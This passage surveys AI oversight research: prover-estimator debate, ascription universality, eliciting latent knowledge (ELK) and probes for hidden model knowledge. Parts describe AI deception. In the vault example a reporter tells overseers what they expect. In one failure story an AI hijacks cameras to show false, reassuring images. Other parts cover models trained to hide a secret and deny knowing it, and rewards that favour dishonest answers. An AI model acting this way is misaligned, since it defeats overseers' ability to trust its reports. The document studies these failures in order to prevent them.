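Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, Alice, is the prover. The other, Bob, is the estimator, and his only task is to give probabilities. The debate proceeds roughly as follows:

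1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is to be correct.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities show that she identified the direction of his error, and loses if they show the opposite.
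4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process for it. In the last round, a human's judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 99.9%, which is consistent. If Alice picks a subclaim to continue with, it is almost certainly true, and she can't gain much because Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

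The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the debate, meaning how many times Alice breaks a claim down, and let ρ be a number that measures how sensitive her argument is. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. And for every strategy that Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

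P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where we can make η as small as we like by giving Bob more compute. So Alice does best by answering correctly. If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium produces an Alice who is correct more than 1 − 5ε of the time. For ε = 1%, that is 95%. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response to it.

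Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound can be large in practice. It grows with 1/η², which is about 650 million for ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%. It also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him.

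### Arguments that depend on every step

The stability condition limits what this protocol can do. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated.

Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies of it support that conclusion, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to change the result, and this argument is stable with ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 steps, every step has to be correct. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

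The paper originally defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. A corrected version from July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

If Alice's only arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and suggest debaters could provide machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for empirical ones. One reader was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Someone suggested in reply that it should, because such arguments can now cause the judge to reject true claims but not to accept false ones.

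That is real progress on safety, but a universal overseer must avoid both mistakes. Suppose a model knows that a computer design has a backdoor, and the only argument for this is a delicate chain of 100 steps. An overseer that rejects the argument doesn't know about the backdoor.

It may be impossible to do much better with cleverer rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one a human can judge.

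For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support her conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If most of them don't, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the papers on her list don't. Bob has about a 26% chance of picking one of these at random. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob could object that her argument was too sensitive to error.

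If Alice's main claim is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so 300 debates will expose her at least 99% of the time. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. This guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

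Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgments if it can learn about those judgments only by asking for them. Suppose an argument has three levels, and every claim depends on 100 subclaims that all have to be true. A judge who has an honest Bob and can see the whole argument still needs 800,000 of the million possible judgments to be right at least 90% of the time. To need fewer, a protocol would have to use some further knowledge of how people judge. Computer scientists have much stronger protocols for judges whose code they can read, but nobody has such code for a human.

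### Tests with language models

Experiments with current models have tested simpler kinds of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and asked a weaker model to judge whether each solution was correct. The strong model argued for its solution without a critic in one condition, and with a critic who could agree or disagree in the other.

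Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. It raised a combined score for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. Adding the critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was about as good as the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pair, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

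Human judges may respond to debate differently than weaker AI models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied whether debate can lead people and language models to the truth despite their prior beliefs, and found that people corrected their judgments but weaker models did not.

The programming problems favored the critic, because it could often show that a program was wrong by giving one input on which the program failed. The critic has no such evidence against an obfuscated argument.

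## Why the work on universality stopped

No one seems to have announced an end to the work on ascription universality. Christiano's five posts on it date from 2019. By the end of 2021 he was working on a different version of the same problem, without the dominance formula and mostly without the word "universality". He explained parts of this change in posts and interviews, but he doesn't seem to have said why he stopped looking for an overseer that meets the definition, so we have to infer his reason.

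### A definition with few readers

Evan Hubinger wrote a full-length reply to the series. In January 2020, Rohin Shah devoted a whole issue of his newsletter to the posts. He admitted that he hadn't really understood them on first reading, and he still declined to give an opinion on the one about hostile computations inside HCH. He found informed oversight the most convincing use.

In August 2020, Adam Shimi complained that nobody was talking about universality, even though Shah and Hubinger both considered it one of the most exciting ideas in the field. He found no debate or criticism. The original post had no comments, and the copy on an alignment research forum had a handful, mostly requests for clarification. He thought many people who could use the idea would never finish the first post because it was so dense, and the other four posts depend on it. He had at first misread the first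 post himself, as a finished definition of a property that lets one system outperform others.

Shimi's guide presented universality as an "open theory problem", where the task is to find the right definition for a collection of intuitions rather than to prove a precise statement like Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi therefore separated the open problems about the concept from those about Christiano's particular definition. Nobody had said exactly what makes an ascription reasonable, or how to reason formally about the beliefs of an overseer that answers in English. Nobody had settled the choice of standpoint either. Shimi added that Christiano's argument relies on a conjecture that every good heuristic has a fairly simple explanation. He believed the conjecture but wanted readers to notice it.

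He also gave people who build interpretability tools a reason to care about universality. Their tools need a property to check for, and universality would be one. Christiano commented on a draft of the guide, so he was still interested then. But little followed, apart from the 2021 post about the Filter and its blue-skin plan.

### Facts that training can't check

Christiano had already begun to describe the problem differently in June 2020, when he divided what a model knows into accessible and inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if we can check it ourselves, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would get this one right too. For example, a model that learns to predict tomorrow may also be able to predict next month.

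Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. We can check its predictions by listening to her, but we can't check what she is thinking. The model may represent her thoughts in detail because they help to explain her words, but it would need extra machinery to describe them to us, and predicting her words doesn't require that machinery. Christiano gave many similar pairs, such as what a bank statement will show and how much money is really in the account, or whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct.

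He argued that we can't ignore inaccessible facts. A company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill. It would lose to competitors that considered them. Similarly, people who relied only on accessible facts could lose to AI systems that used all their own knowledge.

The new definition keeps the central concern of universality, that a model may know something its judge doesn't. It drops the tables of beliefs, the ascription procedures and the standpoint 𝔼, and focuses instead on which facts a training process can bring out. It was no more precise than the old definition, and Christiano said he was ignoring a lot of nuances.

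It also drew attention to a difficulty that the 2019 definition doesn't address. If we reward the model for plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts, it may learn to put its knowledge into words, or it may learn to give whatever answer its trainers would find most believable. The second policy could be simpler, and a capable model could use it to pass any check we devised. An overseer that was already universal would notice this, but Christiano was now asking how training could produce honest answers.

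He concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't solve alignment on their own, because they would eventually run into knowledge that amplification never produces. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about his approach, he said no. He was trying to identify the hard cases, which he suspected would be hard for other approaches too, and he still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy.

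### Giving the human a manual

A month later, Christiano proposed a way to get at some of the missing knowledge. The method became known as imitative generalization. Instead of training a network to predict some data directly, we search for a text Z that would help a human predict it. We choose the text with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where Prior(Z) is how plausible the human finds the text, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that she gives to the correct answer y to a question x if she takes Z as true. The sum covers all the questions in the data. She never has to look at more than one of them at a time.

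In the example of Bob's twitching eye, the sentence "Bob bluffs in 75% of the hands in which he twitches" has a prior of 1 in 1,000, which is a penalty of about 10 bits. After 40 such hands with 30 bluffs, the sentence has improved the human's predictions by a total of only 7.5 bits, so it doesn't belong in the text. After 80 hands with 60 bluffs, the improvement is 15 bits and the sentence is worth including. The human can then use it in new hands, and she knows what she is assuming.

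This is the careful Bayesian reasoning that Christiano wanted from HCH in 2019. The search also resembles his third candidate overseer, in which a perfect optimizer finds the most useful advice. But here we score the text partly by how well it predicts real data, and we search for it with gradient descent, the ordinary method for training neural networks.

For a large body of data, Z might be an entire library. Two models could then debate a question, assuming that everything in the library was true and quoting only the passages they needed. Christiano was excited about this. He wrote that he no longer knew of a candidate obstruction to amplification and debate, and that he had expected to have to rework both more extensively. Beth Barnes was more cautious in her explainer, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, where she called the method "more of a research proposal than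 an algorithm".

### Starting from stories of failure

*My research methodology* (March 2021) describes how Christiano was working by then. He would think of a training method, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he found such a story, he changed the method or looked for a different method. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a competitive method for which he couldn't come up with any such story.

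His story about iterated amplification begins with an AI that has learned a model of physics from a huge number of videos. The model predicts what cameras will record and what happens out of view, such as what code is running on a computer. Finding this model took far more computation than the AI can do while answering a question, and the AI can't have memorized all the intermediate steps. So a team of a human and many copies of the AI can't split the search into pieces that each copy could do.

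Developers who don't trust the physics model give up useful predictions and fall behind their competitors. But if they trust it, their AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and show everyone false, reassuring images. The overseer would approve the plan because it has no way to ask about those computers and get a truthful answer.

Imitative generalization was supposed to help because people would be able to understand the model it found. But Christiano imagined an AI that thinks only in terms of atoms and has learned an easy way to read its data off them, perhaps from the part of the simulation that represents a computer's memory. A text that lets a human make the same predictions must describe all those atoms. Adding a 20-bit sentence that says which atoms are Bob would lower the prior by 20 bits without improving the predictions, so the search would leave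 it out.

The 2021 story repeats the case of Alice and Bob in the simulated room, with a worse outcome. In 2019, Christiano hoped the overseer could start from the partial bridge that the program already used to answer questions. In the 2021 story, the partial bridge reaches the stored data but does not extend to people. He noticed a flaw in the story, since no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. But he thought the same difficulty would arise with any model that was simpler than human concepts and foreign to them.

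The new method kept the 2019 demand that a solution cope with every plausible kind of computation, however strange, and the requirement that safe systems compete with unsafe ones. It dropped the attempt to start from a general property and derive safety from it. Christiano expected to end up with some convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a problem, rather than a literal proof of safety. In May 2021 he narrowed the problem again in a post called "Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers".

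### What Christiano said about his reasons

In February 2021, Christiano commented on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about imitation learners that ask for help when their plausible hypotheses disagree. He thought that for someone with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop, a sufficiently faithful simulation of HCH could be a path to aligned AI. But he added that even this wouldn't solve the problem, because HCH is "probably not aligned".

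He gave no reason for this remark. The remark is about what HCH would do, while universality is about what an overseer knows, so HCH could in principle be universal and still be dangerous. But most of his 2019 arguments used HCH as the overseer, and he had designed Filtered-HCH to catch anything hostile within it. If he no longer expected Filtered-HCH to work, he had less reason to prove that HCH was universal.

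In the same discussion, Christiano described "my approach based on epistemic competitiveness". A hostile civilization inside one of our hypotheses might realize that certain decisions matter much more than others and simulate only those. He wanted a system that would notice this too, rather than having to write down a prior that anticipated every such insight. He made almost the same argument in 2019, when he proposed asking a universal HCH for a prior at least as good as the attackers'.

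In *AMA*, a public question session that began on April 30, 2021, Christiano called epistemic competitiveness "central to my own thinking". He listed it first when somebody asked which important ideas still had no public write-up, or no good one. He didn't say whether it was the same as what he had called universality. If he meant roughly the same thing, he still believed in the goal but was dissatisfied with his five posts about it.

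Christiano was clearer about why he left OpenAI. He said it was largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical research. He would probably have left earlier if Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't left him in charge of the alignment team. In December 2021, he told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that he had spent years mostly writing code until a year earlier. So progress on universality may have been slow after 2019 partly because he was busy with other work.

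When Filan also asked about the strategy of breaking hard tasks into simpler ones, Christiano answered that some things have never been learnable by breaking down a question. To learn the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, somebody has to go and look, or read what somebody else found. A team could in principle reproduce what a network learned by going through all its training data. But the network may know the tower's height without knowing how to work through the data and find it, so copies of the network couldn't do the team's subtasks.

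A manual could state the height. But by then Christiano thought we would be "completely screwed if that manual is in text", because a network can hold knowledge that is hard to write down. It may have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book, and explaining this in words would take much more space than the network's own version. A simulation might contain a billion numbers, and a human who read them all would know where the atoms were without knowing where the people were. Christiano told a reader of his original proposal that the text would have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network to be competitive, and that this might in some sense just restate the original problem.

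### Weighing the explanations

The best-documented reason Christiano changed direction is that amplified humans came to seem unable to access some of what models learn. He made this argument in June 2020, in March 2021 and again in the interview with Filan, each time with a more specific example. Obfuscated arguments gave him another reason for doubt in December 2020. Both reasons cast doubt on particular overseers, but they don't make universality the wrong standard. His failure stories even describe the problem as the 2019 posts would, with a model that knows about the hacked cameras and an overseer that doesn't.

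Another possibility is that the work stalled because nobody had defined a reasonable ascription. Christiano considered this notion the most informal part of his definition of universality, and Shimi listed it as a reason to regard the definition as incomplete. The lack of a definition made theorems hard to prove, and Christiano said in the question session that he liked well-posed problems. But the problem he moved to wasn't well-posed either. In *My research methodology*, he acknowledged that the statement of the alignment problem is incredibly imprecise and said that full precision probably isn't essential for progress.

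In their conversation, Filan asked Christiano about researchers who want to understand basic concepts such as optimization before they try to solve alignment. Christiano said he preferred to work on a concrete problem until he couldn't continue without the concept, because by then he would know what he needed from it. This preference could also explain why he put the definition aside and worked on individual cases. But he wasn't talking about universality, and he had already worked out several uses for it in 2019.

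There is less evidence that he gave up the work because the definition depends on who is judging. He had called that dependence a deficiency, and he no longer referred to a judge's beliefs when he distinguished accessible from inaccessible information in 2020. But he didn't present the change as a correction, and in the interview he still described having accurate beliefs as a subjective condition. He also said that many parts of a neural network could be understood as beliefs, which is close to the reasoning behind his ascription procedures.

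Nobody had proved any system universal. In his 2019 post, Christiano offered only hopes about his idealized candidates. But we would see the same lack of proofs whether the problem was impossible, merely difficult, or neglected.

Other researchers' neglect of the idea is easier to document. In the year and a half after the first post, the public discussion consisted of little more than a reply, a newsletter, a guide and some comments. This neglect helps explain why nobody else continued the work when Christiano moved on, but not why he changed direction, since he had done the original work largely by himself.

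## Later attempts to learn what a model knows

A universal overseer has to work out for itself whatever a model knows. In December 2021, ARC proposed asking the model instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem, known as ELK, of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that nobody can check.

### The diamond and the two reporters

The main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's locks, alarms and motors. Developers have trained one part of the system, the predictor, to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

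People can't follow most of these sequences. One might put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera while a robber carries off the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, and the predictor could get it right only by taking the screen into account.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as clumsy robberies. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

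To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and how they depend on one another. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The humans might have one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". At least two reporters would then do well in training:

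- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It finds the diamond's position and checks whether that position is inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly. When the robber uses the screen, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel any of the training cases, the simulator scores better than the translator because it copies their mistakes.

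### Why better training data isn't enough

Developers could try to include cases where the labeler knows more than an onlooker would. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. A human operator exploits number 9 and labels the case as tampering. An onlooker who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would conclude that nothing was wrong, so a reporter that imitates this onlooker would get the case wrong.

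But a reporter could pass by imitating a more thorough onlooker who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no human knows about.

Amplification or debate might teach people about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone hopes, and they still find a counterexample. Explaining to people what the predictor learned through gradient descent may take far more computation than learning it did. They compare this to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take much less computation than training a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed humans the developers had the resources to educate, and it would fail whenever the predictor used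 knowledge those humans lacked.

The alternative is to find a structural difference between the two reporters and penalize the simulator for it. A penalty on complexity seems to favor the translator when the predictor is small, but it favors the simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which doesn't grow with the predictor. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets larger.

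A cleverer proposal penalizes reporters for relying on things the predictor works out late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera to show a diamond forever before he decides whether to steal the diamond. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe while what happens to the diamond is still undecided, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

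None of these counterexamples shows that ELK is impossible. Christiano gave it perhaps a 50% chance of being solvable in the worst case and put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What ELK keeps from universality

ELK still requires a solution to work however the model turns out and to stay competitive. To be competitive, the model that answers questions must take about as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model and perform about as well at its original task. It must also answer in a natural language, as the overseer did in 2019.

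It drops the standpoint 𝔼, the dominance equation and, most importantly, the need for an overseer who could have reached the same conclusions without the model's help. A training method fails if the resulting model gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

ELK covers only clear cases of knowledge, whereas universality covered every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. Christiano and colleagues list features that together make a strong case that a model knows something, but they don't define knowledge formally. For example, some part of the model's computation should track the fact in question, and this tracking should improve the model's performance, which resembles the "hard work" test.

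The 2019 overseer also needed good estimates of every bounded quantity, but ELK requires answers only to "narrow" questions, which people already understand and which have clear answers. Suppose a model describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and somebody asks whether a chair is the one she sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes if nobody has touched the chair. If somebody has swapped it for an identical one, the answer must not be that nothing happened. But if the swap involved a technology unknown to humans, the model doesn't have to explain it.

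Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and free to learn, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

These limits make some of the 2019 cases easier. In the stock market example, the overseer had to decide whether to trust the 1/3 chance of a rate cut in the program's matrix. Under ELK, leaving out the 1/3 is a failure only if that entry clearly tracks real rate cuts. Christiano and colleagues also put off a problem that the 2019 posts had tried to address: a model may contain a process with goals of its own. They had only a rough hope for dealing with it.

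An honest reporter would still be enough for the incentive argument in many cases. The hospital's overseer could ask whether the fast patch deletes records and set the reward based on the answer. A human simulator would say that every fast patch is sound, because that is what people expect, and the agent would go back to submitting the fast patch every time.

### A theorem about training on behavior

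*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model of ELK and proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest agent.

They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it affects. Some variables are decisions made by an agent, and one is the reward the agent gets during training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

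In one of their examples, an agent reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and says whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the agent may be able to infer it. But the developers have no direct measurement of sunshine either, so there is no arrow in the diagram from sunshine to the reward.

The agent has its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Suppose we ask it about a variable Y after it has observed o. Its answer y is honest if

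Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o)

for every other possible answer y′, where Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. So an honest answer is the agent's best guess, and a truthful answer is one that is actually correct. If a soccer referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct offside call for that reason, he is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the right answer.

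During training, an evaluator compares the agent's answer with its own best guess and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it repeats those mistakes.

The main theorem is about an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method is "indifferent" between agents that do equally well in training. They prove that it may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof goes roughly as follows:

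1. Consider two goals, to give the best guess about the truth and to agree with the evaluator.
2. In every training situation, the evaluator's verdict matches the best guess about the truth, so the same behavior is optimal for both goals.
3. Take an agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator as well as possible in every situation. By step 2, it also performs perfectly in training.
4. Since the training method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly, it may produce this one.
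5. In a new situation where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

For example, suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or incorrect, and all her labels are right. An agent can learn from these labels to predict either whether a program is correct or whether she would label it correct. The two predictions differ when a program has a flaw too subtle for her to notice.

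### Whether it applies to an overseer who can look inside

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Christiano and colleagues had already argued informally in 2021 that developers would need information beyond a reporter's behavior, since many reporters behave identically in training.

An overseer who can inspect the model may be able to provide that information. If she could see that a reporter was running a model of human reasoning, she could reject it in favor of one that reads the predictor's variables. Her method would no longer be indifferent, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The formal model can't represent this kind of inspection, because it describes an agent only by how it would behave in each situation. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide feedback for training honest systems.

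Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know", so it isn't enough for developers to hope that gradient descent happens to prefer the translator. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty from behavior alone. It doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, though the paper's title suggests a stronger result than the theorem gives.

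They also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. So behavior isn't enough even when there is no need to translate between two sets of variables. An overseer who looks inside a real model also has to work out how the model's variables correspond to their own.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator would be wrong somewhere. Using a universal overseer, which knows everything the agent knows, may not be enough to remove the incentive for dishonesty. If the reward depends only on the overseer's best guess, honesty may not be the agent's best strategy even when the overseer knows strictly more than the agent.

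Suppose the agent thinks a dam has a 64% chance of being safe, and the overseer will also read an inspection report. The report has a 40% chance of making the overseer certain that the dam is safe. Otherwise, the overseer will think the dam has a 40% chance of being safe. (This is consistent with the agent's estimate, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.) The agent's honest answer is "safe". But 60% of the time, the overseer's best guess will be "unsafe", so the agent can expect a higher reward for answering "unsafe".

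The problem disappears if the overseer gives a reward equal to the probability it assigns to the agent's answer. The agent can then expect a reward of 0.64 for answering "safe" and 0.36 for "unsafe". Christiano's incentive argument already uses a reward of this kind. With such rewards, an agent that only tries to predict what reward a universal overseer will give still has an incentive to answer honestly.

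### Measuring what models know but don't say

Researchers have tried to read knowledge directly from language models. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, used 12 datasets to train models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Linear probes, especially those applied to the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. When Bob's name appeared, the model's answers separated true statements from false ones much less well. The best type of probe recovered 89% of that loss, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

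Zorik Gekhman and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in models that nobody had trained to give wrong answers. In "Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" (2025), they paired each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and measured how well a model knows the answer by the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. For example, two correct answers and three incorrect ones make six pairs. If the correct answer ranks higher in five, the score is 5/6.

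They calculated this score in two ways, ranking answers by probabilities that anyone can observe in the model's output to measure external knowledge, and with a probe to measure internal knowledge. Across three openly available models, the internal score was on average 40% higher than the external score in relative terms. In some cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

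In "Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models" (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested whether another language model could guess the secret using various techniques. One of the most effective was to write the first few words of the secret-keeping model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to the network's internal activity.

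Adam Karvonen and colleagues may have built the closest thing to ELK's reporter in "Activation Oracles" (2025). They trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in English. The trained models could recover facts that the other model had learned through additional training, even when those facts didn't appear in its prompt.

### What a probe shows about belief

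The results on hidden factual knowledge pass a simple version of the "hard work" test. A linear probe can hardly contain the answer to a question it has never seen, so the information must come from the model. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model knows which answer is right, in the sense that matters for universality, and a universal overseer would have to know it too.

However, the probe only has to recognize a correct answer, which is often much easier than coming up with one, for people as well as for models. If nobody thinks of the correct answer, the probe can't rank it. An overseer relying on the probe could check a suggested answer but couldn't find the answer by asking the model.

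A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe trained on the recordings of the go-kart with the hard drive might find a great deal that never affected the driving. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can change the relevant internal activity and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein list use as one of four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief, along with accuracy, coherence, and uniformity across different subjects. Coherence is hard to achieve even in simple cases. In an earlier paper, "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", they found that probes trained on plain statements could fail on the negations of those statements. A probe that counts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris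 is not in France" as true is presumably not detecting what the model believes about Paris.

Even a probe that passes all four tests might be detecting what people believe. Most of these experiments take their labels from sources that people consider reliable, so "true" and "people think it's true" nearly always coincide. This is the choice between the translator and the simulator again. Researchers can separate the two with questions that people tend to get wrong, but only if the researchers know the right answers. The experiments with planted secrets have a similar limit, because somebody had to know each secret to plant it.

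Christiano and colleagues raised this issue for interpretability in general. If a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can find it fairly easily, though they might still confuse it with a neuron that represents whether people think the diamond is there. The task is harder when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity. Researchers who search through enough complicated functions may find one that fits their data but has nothing to do with what the model knows.

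### From answers to explanations

The 2021 report presents one way to tell the reporters apart as vague but probably its most exciting idea. A diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes is likely to be there after 11. Both reporters give answers that fit this pattern, but for different reasons. The translator's answers fit because the predictor connects where the diamond is at one moment to where it is at the next. The simulator's fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If we could define precisely what it means for a pattern to hold for a reason, we could reject the simulator.

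Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies a related idea directly to the vault. We ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, rather than whether it is still there. A real diamond and a picture on a screen can produce the same video, but the predictor arrives at that video differently in each case. This approach needs no reporter and no translation into English, but it only warns us that something is unusual, while ELK would also let us ask what had happened.

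To make this work, ARC needs a theory of what counts as an explanation. Part of its answer is the heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The arguments don't have to be proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes two properties a good estimator should have.

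Suppose Y is the sum of twenty digits from deep in the decimal expansion of √2. Before anyone computes the digits, a sensible estimate is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. If an argument shows that the first of these digits is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A further argument would reveal the second digit and change the estimate again. But until we see that argument, our best guess at the new estimate should also be 90.5. This property is called iterated estimation. In symbols,

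G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G is the estimator, Π is a set of arguments, and Π′ contains only some of them.

By itself, this is like expecting an overseer's estimates to be neither too high nor too low on average, a test that even the anti-expert passes. The second property, error orthogonality, is stronger. It requires that the estimator expect no correlation between the error in its better-informed estimate and any estimate it could make with fewer arguments. If w is one of those less informed estimates, and Π″ is any part of Π, then

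G(Y · w | Π″) = G(G(Y | Π) · w | Π″)

This has the same form as the dominance equation with a weight instead of a property Φ. The coin game shows why the weight matters. Let w be the model's estimate of X, which depends only on the bit a. The average of X · w is 5/16. If the overseer sees both a and b, the average of its own estimate times w is also 5/16. If it sees only b, that average is 1/4, so it does not satisfy the equation.

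The main difference from dominance is that the better-informed estimate already includes every argument behind the less informed one. The property therefore compares an estimator with itself. It doesn't help an overseer that lacks the argument a model relies on, or provide a way to extract such an argument from a network. It also applies to mathematical expressions, so a claim about a diamond would first need a mathematical definition.

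### Competing with random sampling

*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted that year, which is to estimate a neural network's average behavior better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that whatever we can estimate by sampling, we can estimate at least as well by a "mechanistic" method, which works from the structure of the computation. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, ARC had found that methods that use a network's internals could beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

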